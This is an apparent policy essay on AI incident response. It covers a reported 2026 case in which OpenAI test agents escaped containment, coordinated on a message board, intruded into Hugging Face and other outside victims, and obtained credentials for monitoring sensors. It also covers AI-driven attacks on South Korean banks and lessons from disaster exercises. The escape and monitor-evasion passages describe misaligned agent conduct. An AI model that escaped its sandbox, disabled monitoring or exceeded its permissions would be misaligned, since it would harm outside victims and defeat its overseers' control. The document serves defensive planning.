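Well before July, the US government had accepted the need to prepare. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine, and Raunak and Cihon (2026) reminded a federal workshop of this on 14 May in *AI Incident Management*. Two days earlier, an OpenAI agent had left its first message for other agents. At the same workshop, Saul (2026), who runs an incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to draw up a containment decision tree in advance, setting out what they can isolate without breaking essential services and the consequences of doing nothing.

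NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA (the electronic intelligence agency) and CISA published detailed guidance on 16 October, three months after the intrusion. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI. This is the government's preferred term for AI, and here it doesn't mean a machine that outthinks humanity. The government's definition of an "SI agent" would fit an ordinary coding assistant that can use tools. The workshop was about "AI incident management" when it took place in May, but had been renamed by November.

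The agencies count an event as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions. By these criteria, OpenAI probably had a control incident in late May and certainly had one by 5 July.

The table applies each practice to the three cases. The right-hand column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the summer.

| Stage | Practice | What it might have changed |
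|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | A short list of permitted addresses, if it held, would have kept the agents away from all three victims |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | A severity scale would have told on-call staff to stop the run on 27 June |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | A daily check of what agents send to outside websites could have cut the police delay from two months to a day or so |
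| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Staged escapes could have shown which kinds of internet access set off no alarm |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | A shared record would have put the May observation in front of the people handling the 5 July incident |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | A tested cut-off could have saved most of the five and a half hours on 19 July |
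| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Tests would not have restarted on 7 July with an outbound route still open |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Comparing technical evidence on 17 July might have revealed the connection up to three days sooner |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Australia could have heard within days of OpenAI's discovery, whenever that was |
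| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Other developers could have searched for the same behaviour in July |

Verifying containment before a restart would probably have done the most to protect Hugging Face, because it applies at the last point when OpenAI's leaders knew of a serious breach and still had time to act. For the police department, monitoring matters most, because the reporting practices can't help until somebody has noticed a problem.

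Developers often switch safeguards off during hacking tests to measure what a model can do. That is a good reason to remove refusals but not monitoring, since a monitor that silently alerts a person doesn't change the model's score. OpenAI later ran its production review system on a set of the agents' recorded actions and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. This is encouraging, but the check covered runs already known to be bad, so it doesn't show how often the system would have raised false alarms on good ones.

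OpenAI's figures also suggest where to look first. Before the incident, none of its models had ever correctly solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

A developer can identify such tasks in advance. It could limit how long an agent may spend on them, give the agent an acceptable way to stop trying, or at least monitor those runs more closely.

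In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is right for restarts, but applying it carelessly to pauses could make matters worse, because a phone call and perhaps a long briefing would delay the pause when speed matters most. An engineer on duty should be able to pause a run alone, but only an executive should be able to resume it after a serious breach.

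The agencies also ask developers to define severity scores, but leave the scores themselves for future work. Until there is an official scale, each company has to write its own, so two companies may grade the same event differently.

### What victims still lack

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, published on 3 December, Parnes (2026) criticised the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is largely fair. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents. The practices say that the developer should contact victims, and that victims should have a channel for reporting incidents to the developer. But victims can't use that channel if they don't know whose agent was involved. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know which model was behind the attack when it published its disclosure.

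It was reasonable for the agencies to write for developers, because the best protection for victims is to stop an agent before it reaches them, and one document can't also instruct every hospital and police force. But potential victims need their own instructions. SANS asks whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. Hugging Face, the Australian government and the Philadelphia police might all have lacked such a plan in June.

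Developers could make their agents traceable by attaching their name and telephone number to every request their test agents send to outside websites. An administrator puzzled by a request could then call the developer the same day. An agent that had broken its limits might remove the label, so this would work better for blunders such as the police tip than for determined intrusions.

### Schemes for severe cases

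The three incidents of 2026 ended with people in control. Two schemes address cases in which that is in doubt.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in 2025. It grades events by severity and persistence, from a mild "deviation", through the far more serious "bounded" loss of control, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and catastrophic. Apollo's main concern is a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems already have the means to cause a serious loss of control and a misaligned goal or a malfunction could trigger it. Since nobody can reliably prevent these triggers, Apollo recommends limiting three things that people control today: where they deploy a system, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do.

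Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the response into automatic circuit-breakers and authorised escalation, in which a person with the right authority decides. This division specifies who or what acts in the first minutes, which Apollo's grades do not.

Apollo's approach would have been more useful to OpenAI in May. The agents shared a server and a set of credentials, and Apollo would cut back that kind of access and permission. Its grades would have helped less. Because the companies contained the Hugging Face intrusion, it would probably rank as a deviation, along with much smaller mishaps. An on-call engineer needs finer distinctions near the bottom of the scale, where nearly all incidents will fall.

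By 19 July, Gruetzemacher's division fits the problem better. The agents started reading OpenAI's secrets less than three hours after the alert, so any response that began with finding an executive was likely to be late. A circuit-breaker that isolated the test machines as soon as the alert fired would have let people discuss the rest of the response afterwards.

Automatic pauses will often be wrong, so a developer should estimate the extra work and harm they could cause before relying on them. If a developer runs 1,000 tests a week and the breaker wrongly stops 2% of them, checking those 20 pauses at two hours each would occupy one engineer full time, which a large laboratory can easily afford. Wrongly pausing an agent that schedules surgery could do serious harm, so in that setting the breaker should suspend the agent's riskier permissions and hand the work to staff.

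The breaker also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring sensors, and an agent that can disable monitoring may also be able to disable the breaker. The developer's breaker can't stop an agent running on computers outside the developer's control. Cloud companies would have to act, probably on a government's order, and the government must already have the authority to give it. There may be no useful response to a strict loss of control, which is the best argument for Apollo's emphasis on restrictions beforehand.

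### A plan for a control incident

The roles below are suggestions. Each needs a named person and a deputy, and the plan has to work on a Sunday.

**First hour**

1. An automatic breaker or the engineer on duty pauses the run that set off the alert, along with every run that shares a server or credentials with it. Neither needs permission.
2. The engineer saves the logs and the state of the machines where agents can't alter them, and deletes nothing.
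3. The incident lead calls in one person each from security, alignment and the team that runs the agent, on a channel the agent can't read.
4. The lead asks whether the agent could have reached anything outside the company. If nobody can rule it out within the hour, the team assumes that it did and blocks outbound connections for that model.

**First day**

5. Security engineers search other runs for the same behaviour, going back at least 90 days. OpenAI's earliest trace was 90 days older than the alert of 19 July.
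6. They replace every password and key that the agent could have read.
7. The head of security calls each organisation that the agent may have touched, even if the facts are incomplete, and gives it times, addresses and account names to search for. A named engineer stays available to compare evidence.
8. The head of security also calls the government contact, whether or not a law such as California's SB 53 requires it.
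9. Executives decide whether customers can safely keep using the model, and record their reasons.

**First week**

10. The head of infrastructure lists every copy of the model, including versions trained from it, and confirms in writing that each affected one has stopped.
11. Outside reviewers try to repeat the escape in the repaired environment. Tests resume only when a named executive has read their findings and signed the restart.
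12. The company publishes what happened, which earlier signs it missed and what other developers should look for, with a date for the full report.

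## Preparing for attackers who use AI agents

A developer can switch off its own agent when it misbehaves, but when someone uses an agent to attack a bank, the bank can't switch it off and often the developer can't either. The attacker also intends harm and can try again after a failure. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to contain its models and never meant them to attack Hugging Face.

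An attacker may be running a model that anyone can download, so that no provider can see the requests or close the account. Developers can police their own services and give defenders access to good models. Banks, hospitals and utilities control the systems under attack, so only they can disconnect them. Governments hear from many victims and can warn everyone else, and they can pay for defences that small operators can't afford.

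### From forecast to attack

Tests showed AI systems getting better at hacking well before attacks using AI agents became common. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found in 2023 that AI systems could barely complete apprentice-level hacking tasks. By 2026, the best models completed up to 73% of expert-level tasks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each finished a simulated 32-step network intrusion without help, though the simulated networks were small and weakly defended.

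By then there had already been a real case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that agents did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic reported publicly that November that it had banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities, and it advised security teams to try using AI for defence. It could ban the accounts only because the attackers were using its own service.

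In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues forecast that attackers would soon strike many organisations and sectors at once. They also expected attackers to divide the work among several companies' models, so that no company would see enough to recognise an attack. Their 12 recommendations included identity credentials for AI agents and a global exchange for information about attacks. Much of this would take years to negotiate and build, but the attacks on South Korea's financial firms came to light four months after the forecast.

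### South Korea's banks

South Korean banks had accepted the warning by late July. The country's financial sector had not yet reported a major incident involving autonomous AI hacking, but industry officials called early preparation essential, according to *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* (Lee, 2026). Woori Financial Group had launched an AI tool in May to test its defences, and Shinhan Bank had been using AI for similar tests since June. Hana Financial Group was introducing its system in phases, and KB Kookmin Bank was still building one.

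In June 2026, regulators also temporarily exempted AI tools used in cybersecurity from "network separation" rules. Since 2013, these rules had required financial firms to keep their internal networks apart from the internet, which restricted their use of outside AI services.

The first breach became public on 30 September. By 3 November, the authorities had received reports of 40 incidents at 37 companies (Park, 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). The incidents exposed more than 473,000 records, and thieves took at least 1 billion won (about $740,000).

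Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a freely available Chinese-language system that uses AI to automate security testing. The security firm CrowdStrike thought the attacker had run ARTEX mainly with a DeepSeek model, and had used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). If CrowdStrike is right, the attacker used products from four AI companies, much as the May forecast had described.

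The banks had focused their preparations on new tools, but many financial firms still lacked basic security measures. Regulators inspected 555 firms and found deficiencies at 130, including missing software updates and a lack of 24-hour monitoring. The deficiencies persisted despite repeated official warnings after earlier breaches, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The chairman of the Financial Services Commission told parliament that "even in some very basic areas, our response has been inadequate."

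Basic failings can't be the whole explanation, because the published figures don't show how many of the victims were among the 130. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before, and all three lost customer data. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) describes how the attackers tried systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents instead of directly attacking the banks' core networks. A bank that lists only its own core systems when it plans for an attack will miss these other systems.

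### The American alerts

The FBI warned about ARTEX in November, when several groups had already been using it since at least August. CISA followed with a broader alert on 30 November. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA wants organisations to install updates promptly, put fewer systems on the internet, limit what each account can do, and name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions".

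The FBI launched a 90-day campaign called Countershift the same day, and its director promoted it on 1 December. All 55 of the bureau's field offices are taking part, and any organisation can ask for help. The campaign's first piece of advice is to decide in advance who can act in an emergency, which protections take effect automatically, and who may approve a response that could interrupt an essential service (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*).

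Harry Thomas, a co-founder of the security company Frenos, welcomed both efforts but told Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, "I think we're late." CISA's alert did come two months after the first South Korean breach became public. But CISA says these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more targets, so an organisation that had followed its older advice would already have taken most of the steps in the alert. The newer and more urgent step is deciding who may act without asking for approval, which an organisation can do in an afternoon.

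### Three hours

Attackers using ARTEX have sometimes gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (an administrator's control over important systems) in less than three hours. Otto (2026) notes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI did not say how often this happens, but Canadian officials have dealt with incidents that were just as fast. Three hours is a sensible figure to plan for, even if most attacks take longer.

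Suppose an attack on a bank begins at two on a Sunday morning. To keep the attacker from gaining privileged access, the bank needs

detect + verify + decide + isolate ≤ 180 minutes.

The table uses invented times to compare four ways of preparing. Under the approval chain, the engineer on duty calls a manager, who calls a director, who wants a lawyer's advice.

| Step (minutes) | Approval chain | Approval chain with faster tools | Authority agreed in advance | Both improvements |
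|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Verify | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Decide | 120 | 120 | 5 | 5 |
| Isolate | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 270 | 210 | 155 | 95 |
| Result | 90 late | 30 late | 25 to spare | 85 to spare |

Settling the decision in advance is enough by itself, and it costs far less than halving the time for detection and verification, which isn't enough on its own. The bank could also isolate the affected system first and verify afterwards, which would take 95 minutes even with the old tools.

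The margin disappears if attackers get faster. Against a 90-minute attack, even the bank with both improvements would be five minutes late. It would have to isolate some systems automatically or before anyone had verified the alert.

An attacker with privileged access may still need time to find and copy data, so a response that misses the deadline can still limit the damage. Detection may also be easier than the speed of these attacks suggests. Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use these tools "trade stealth for speed", and CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect later agents to vary their behaviour and blend in with legitimate software, so a bank shouldn't assume that attacks will stay this easy to detect.

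### Isolating systems without waiting

Letting staff disconnect any system without approval would be as dangerous as never letting them do so. Whether they need approval should depend on what would stop working.

| Effect of isolation | At a bank | At a hospital | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interruption | Suspend access for contractors and loan agents | Disconnect suppliers' remote access | Security officer on duty, before verification |
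| Interrupts a service that has a fallback | Take online banking offline | Take patient records offline | Security officer with one duty manager at the bank, or with the senior clinician on duty at the hospital |
| Could endanger patients or other institutions | Stop payments to other banks | Disconnect equipment in operating theatres | A named executive and the central bank, or the clinicians using the equipment |

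The first row would have been useful in South Korea, because systems used by contractors and loan agents were among those the attackers tried. Customers would hardly notice if a bank suspended these systems for an hour on a Sunday night.

If the bank's duty manager doesn't object within a few minutes, the officer should go ahead. At the hospital, silence shouldn't count as consent, because someone may be relying on the records to choose a drug dose at that moment. Equipment in an operating theatre also shouldn't be disconnected automatically.

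Critics of isolation in advance can point out that false alarms will interrupt services, and that an attacker who knows the rule could trigger them deliberately to make a hospital shut itself down. These are good reasons to keep automatic isolation to the first row and to limit how many systems it can disconnect at once, but they don't justify leaving the officer without any authority.

The operator bears most of the burden, in planning time and interrupted business, and customers bear some inconvenience. A regulator can help by promising not to punish operators for reasonable false alarms. Small operators may first need help finding out what they can disconnect. Thomas gives the example of someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out which systems can go offline without stopping the water.

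### Better models for defenders

A bank can shorten the first two steps by using a capable AI model. Woori says its tool cut security assessments from about two weeks to less than 12 hours, which makes daily testing practical. But a commercial model may refuse security work, as Hugging Face's responders found, unless its developer has vetted the user.

Giving vetted defenders access to a model is easiest to justify when attackers can download one of similar ability, because refusing the defenders then protects hardly anyone. If the model is much stronger than anything attackers can download, the developer should approve fewer people and monitor their use closely. Contractors obtained a key to restricted Anthropic models in April 2026, so an approved list does not guarantee that only approved people can use a model.

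South Korea's network separation rule kept useful AI services out of financial firms, but it also made it harder for intruders to spread. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Park that every additional outside connection gives hackers another opportunity. Hwang would vary the degree of separation according to each system's importance. That seems better than abolishing the rule or keeping it everywhere, since a bank can let an AI service read copies of its security logs without connecting the service to its payment system.

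The change is also slow. Officials had discussed relaxing the rules since June 2026, and a task force has until the end of March 2027 to produce a plan. A firm that waits for that plan will have gone at least nine months without a permanent right to use the tools.

The campaign offers only weak evidence that AI testing helps. Shinhan had been using it since June and still lost data on about 25,000 customers, far more than KB Kookmin (119) or Hana (89). Woori, which had used its tool since May, was not among the four affected banks that regulators had named by mid-October. Luck could easily explain the difference between Shinhan and Woori, since they are only two banks.

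The bank also has to repair the flaws it finds, so it should budget for repairs as well as the tool. If a weekly test finds 15 flaws and the staff can repair only ten a week, 50 will remain unrepaired after ten weeks. The developer would normally pay for vetting, and the bank would pay for the model and the staff. Hospitals and small utilities will probably need a discount or a grant.

### Telling the next target

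Sharing information matters more when one attacker can pursue many organisations at once. Seven South Korean firms had reported leaks by 5 October and 37 by 3 November. A precise warning from the first seven might have helped some of the other 30. The reporting dates don't show how many, because companies were still checking their systems for old intrusions and some may already have been breached before the first warning.

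The FBI wants victims to call early so that it can alert others, but victims who report could face lawsuits or a fine. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that some organisations also dislike receiving alerts because they may later have to answer for how they responded. That discomfort is useful because it makes an accepted warning harder to ignore.

The exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose would combine evidence from AI developers, cloud companies and other providers. It might have helped in South Korea if each of the four companies held part of the evidence. It would reveal much less about an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers, so victims' logs would still be essential.

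Limits on sharing information across borders are a further obstacle. Britain's government has proposed limiting international information-sharing under a new cybersecurity bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That would exclude South Korea, whose banks were among the first to face such a campaign. Governments have good reasons to restrict sensitive reports to close allies, but they could share technical signs of an attack more widely than the names of victims or details of their weaknesses.

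A warning is of little use to an organisation with nobody on duty to read it. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody monitoring overnight. Eichenbaum and Thomas both want federal money for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. If one monitoring desk cost $1.5 million a year, a small utility couldn't afford it alone, but 50 utilities could share it for $30,000 each, or the government could pay for all of it.

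Sharing works less well for the specialists who repair systems after an attack, because everyone may need them at once. Incident-response firms recently saw 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). If a firm has staff for 100 cases and receives 150, a third of the victims must wait. A hospital should ask its contractor how many other clients it has promised immediate help, and the hospital's own staff should be able to manage the first day alone.

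### Working by hand

A hospital can isolate its systems more readily if it knows how to work without them. The last of Countershift's six goals is to "operate through disruption" (Caputo, 2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*).

Suppose taking a hospital's records offline for a day would cost $2 million in cancelled treatment, or $500,000 if the staff can work on paper. If isolation would prevent a $10 million loss, the cost-loss rule gives these thresholds:

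without a fallback: $2 million ÷ $10 million = 20%

with a fallback: $500,000 ÷ $10 million = 5%.

With the paper forms, the hospital can therefore act on much weaker evidence. If 2,000 employees each spend four hours a year practising, at $50 an hour, the hospital pays $400,000 a year. The practice makes each day offline cost $1.5 million less, so it pays for itself if the hospital expects at least one day offline about every four years. It would also help during a power cut or a failed software update.

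Working on paper is much slower, and staff may misread a dose or miss an allergy that the computer would have flagged. The hospital should decide beforehand which treatments will continue, which patients it will send elsewhere, and at what point working by hand becomes more dangerous than reconnecting. It also needs recent printed copies of the most important records, because nurses with only blank forms can't check what a patient was taking yesterday.

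A large bank can't go back to paper in the same way. If it has two million daily users and 500 branches that can each serve 200 people a day, the branches can help 100,000 customers, or only 5%. Staff can handle urgent cases such as wages and emergency cash by hand, but most customers will depend on a second computer system. That system should have separate passwords and administrators, or an attacker who disables the first may disable the second too.

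Banks have a commercial reason to pay for this. Demand deposits at South Korea's five largest lenders fell by about 3%, or 20 trillion won, in the 11 days after the first breach became public, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). Deposits move for many reasons, so the attacks may not have caused all of the fall, but it was about 20,000 times the 1 billion won known to have been stolen. Public hospitals and water utilities don't face the same pressure, because patients and households usually can't move to a competitor. Their fallback systems will probably need public money, and the funder should ask to see staff use those systems.

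## Testing readiness by exercise and audit

Governments and companies can test a whole emergency response by having the people responsible work through an invented disaster. But an exercise helps little unless someone then fixes what went wrong. Officials ran large exercises before Hurricane Katrina and before COVID-19 that revealed many of the weaknesses the real events later exposed, but they fixed only some of them in time.

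### A hurricane called Pam

In 1998 Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans, and officials began to ask whether the city could handle a direct hit. Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for a planning exercise in August 2000. After delays and a funding cut, FEMA did not hold the exercise until July 2004, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006).

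About 300 local, state and federal officials spent eight days working through the effects of "Hurricane Pam", a fictional, slow-moving storm with winds of 120 miles an hour. In the scenario, most of New Orleans was under 10 to 20 feet of water, more than a million people evacuated, and as many as 60,000 died. The officials drafted plans for rescue, shelter, medical care and supplies, which state and local governments were supposed to turn into detailed instructions.

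Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months after the Hurricane Pam exercise. Two days before it reached land, a FEMA briefing warned that its effects would exceed those of the simulated storm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *A Failure of Initiative* concluded that officials had only partly acted on the exercise's lessons. Scott Wells of FEMA told the House investigators that the state had agreed to write fuller plans in six areas and had made progress in one, medical evacuation.

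Local officials blamed FEMA. Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in Jefferson Parish, had understood from the exercise that federal supplies would start arriving after two or three days, but substantial help took 11 days. People also disagreed about whether the Pam plan was binding, so each side could believe the other had broken a promise. Some officials regarded the plan as a contract, while Madhu Beriwal, whose company wrote it, called it a general guide.

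The exercise also left out evacuation before the storm and the possibility of the levees breaking. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, attributed this to the funding cut. Beriwal said that FEMA wanted to concentrate on the aftermath because earlier exercises had dealt with evacuation. When the levees did break, the authorities had no adequate plan for people without cars.

Louisiana made its request five years before Katrina and waited almost four years for the exercise. FEMA and the state then postponed a session planned for September 2004, and the critical workshops did not resume until late July 2005, a month before the storm. The Senate committee's final report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that the Pam exercise had put officials at every level on notice, and that Louisiana should have thought harder about covering the gaps in federal funding with its own money.

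### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British rehearsal that began in the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic. The disease would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals, social care and mortuary services could not expand enough. They concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

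Ministers accepted the warning. In February 2017 Theresa May, the prime minister, told a national security committee that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. But nobody at the meeting mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month and expected it to finish its work in early 2018. In August 2017 a senior official warned that the health department had not committed enough resources, and the deadline slipped by a year. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

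Like Pam, Cygnus left out some of the hardest measures. Participants had no chance to test whether they could stop the disease spreading, and no British exercise before COVID-19 covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Britain had to build a large testing and tracing system from scratch during the pandemic.

Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together local emergency services, took part in the exercise. Secrecy kept the lessons from people who needed them. The Local Government Association obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. The inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

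American officials had even less time to act on the results of their exercises. Crimson Contagion, a 2019 series of exercises, ended in August with a four-day test involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill, according to HuffPost.

The health department, HHS, found that it had no way to direct other departments during a pandemic and not enough money to pay for the response. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) put the immediate need at more than $10 billion and warned that the country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines. The covering memo is dated 9 December 2019. Federal disease specialists learned of the outbreak that became COVID-19 three weeks later, on 30 December (Senate Committee on Homeland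 Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022).

HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. Some of this criticism is unfair, because nobody could have built a mask industry between August and December. But officials could have decided sooner who was in charge. During the exercise, HHS and FEMA each sent their own briefings to the White House, causing confusion about which were official. When COVID-19 came, officials from eight of ten states told Congress's auditor that emergency managers and health authorities were coordinating poorly.

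GAO counted 74 biological exercises involving several federal agencies from 2009 to 2019. Its *Biodefense* (2021) examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, and found 155 problems that affected more than one agency. About two-thirds concerned coordination or sharing information. The agencies did not routinely review results together to find out why the same problems recurred. GAO did not check whether each problem had been fixed, and officials told it that preparedness had steadily improved since 2009. But the government ran an exercise every seven or eight weeks for 11 years and still doesn't know who is in charge, so it does not need more exercises of the same kind.

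### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people but could not work. One of his examples is the oil industry's planning for a huge spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Nobody had cleaned up a spill of that size, so the planners relied on guesses drawn from smaller spills, where the clean-up had mostly failed. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of the oil. The people who write such plans are not necessarily lying. Regulators demand a plan, and writing one is easier than admitting that nobody could carry it out.

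Parts of the Pam plan fit this description. The plan included colour-coded diagrams showing where to put pallets, traffic cones and rubbish bins at supply points, but it did not name the hospitals or airports that would be used. Using a hospital requires its consent, unlike deciding where to put a traffic cone.

Committees can reassure people in the same way. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he took comfort from the follow-up to Cygnus because "there was a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen", but the board stopped meeting four months after he took office.

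Clarke's label of "fantasy" should apply to plans that depend on people, equipment or permission that nobody has, not to every unfinished plan. Louisiana's medical plan was almost complete when Katrina struck, and officials said it proved invaluable. If a developer's plan relies on its cloud provider to isolate machines within ten minutes, for example, a sceptical reader can ask for the provider's written agreement and the date of the last test.

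### Evidence that exercises help

Pam also provides some of the better evidence for holding exercises. Afterwards, Louisiana's transport officials improved their plan for opening inbound motorway lanes to outbound traffic, adjusted traffic lights and arranged to stop roadworks. More than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before Katrina arrived. The Louisiana National Guard used lessons about distributing food and water, and the state health department adopted a method for assessing rescued people. State and local officials argued that such ideas had reduced the harm, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

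This evidence is weaker than it looks. The transport officials had also learned from real hurricanes, and Pam itself did not cover evacuation, so the traffic plan was not solely a result of the exercise. Much of the other evidence is testimony from officials who had reason to defend their work. Exercises are also hard to compare because, as the National Academies note, American agencies have no standard way of reviewing them.

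South Korea and Taiwan learned from real outbreaks rather than exercises. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, South Korea built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Both countries detected and isolated COVID-19 cases early. Their success suggests that fixing weaknesses matters more than how an institution finds them. Finding them through an exercise does far less damage than finding them through an epidemic, but institutions forget exercises more easily.

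### Designing an exercise for an AI developer

Suppose Tern, an invented AI developer, wants to know whether it could handle a control incident at a weekend. It should begin with objectives that a clock can settle. "Improve crisis coordination" can't fail, so it isn't much use as an objective. Tern chooses these:

- Someone with authority decides whether to stop the model within 15 minutes of the request.
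- Engineers stop every copy within an hour of the order.
- The government and any outside victim hear from Tern within four hours of the first alert.

The people who would make the decisions have to take part. If the chief executive sends a deputy, the exercise will test the deputy's decisions instead of the chief executive's. Tern should also invite the engineers who trained the model. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services points out in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* that recovery depends on such engineers, who may never have taken part in an incident response. The cloud provider and the government contact should play their own roles.

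Information then arrives on a timetable, as it would in a real incident, and some of it is wrong.

| Minutes | What the players learn | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent in a test has used a password that nobody gave it | Whether the engineer on duty pauses the run without asking |
| 15 | The organisers take away the head of security's phone | Whether a deputy answers |
| 40 | A hospital software company reports strange traffic from Tern | Whether anyone offers it technical evidence |
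| 60 | Three hundred hospitals use the same model, and stopping it would interrupt their work | Whether executives can choose between two kinds of harm |
| 90 | A pause would cost Tern a $40 million contract due for signature on Monday | Whether money changes a safety decision |
| 120 | The software company finds that half of the traffic was its own | Whether players revise what they believe |

The decision at 60 minutes should be a painful one. If the organisers provide a spare model for the hospitals, executives can avoid the choice and will learn nothing about how they would make it. Players should write down their decision and the time before they see the next item, so that nobody can claim afterwards that they were about to act. The organisers should also list what they have left out because it is expensive, embarrassing or hard to simulate, and put at least one of those things back,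 since Pam and Cygnus give reason to be particularly suspicious of such omissions.

A tabletop exercise like this tests decisions but not the systems needed to carry them out, so Tern also needs a drill in which engineers stop a test copy of the model. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity told the NIST workshop that containing an agent means limiting what it has permission to do, since isolating part of a network may not be enough. He added that an investigation fails without records captured before the incident. The drill should therefore include withdrawing an agent's permissions and reconstructing its last hour of activity.

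The exercise also has to cover more than the first day, because it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan for that period before deployment. Tern could hold a second session set three weeks after the failure, when the cause is still unknown and the hospitals want their model back.

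Each fault should become a corrective action with an owner, a deadline and a test. "Communicate better with government" has none of these. A usable version would be "By 31 January, the head of security obtains the number of a duty officer at the federal cybersecurity agency, and reaches that officer at three in the morning." Tern should close the action only after someone repeats the step that failed. Before the exercise, it should also set aside money to fix the faults found, because Pam's organisers struggled to pay even for the follow-up sessions.

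Britain's Covid inquiry wanted governments to report their findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and publish an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The government now publishes progress updates on the inquiry's recommendations, the latest in June 2025 (UK Government (2025)). But ministers avoided creating the independent statutory body that the inquiry's chair considered most important (Markson (2025), *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). An AI developer may release another model within six months, so that deadline is too long. Two weeks for findings and 90 days for ordinary repairs seems more reasonable, with longer deadlines for anything that takes time to build.

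Tern's lawyers may object to writing any of this down. The National Academies list fear of liability among the obstacles to useful reviews. The fear is reasonable, because anyone suing the company would want a list of its known faults, especially if nobody had repaired them. Tern can keep its record short and factual, and discuss blame elsewhere.

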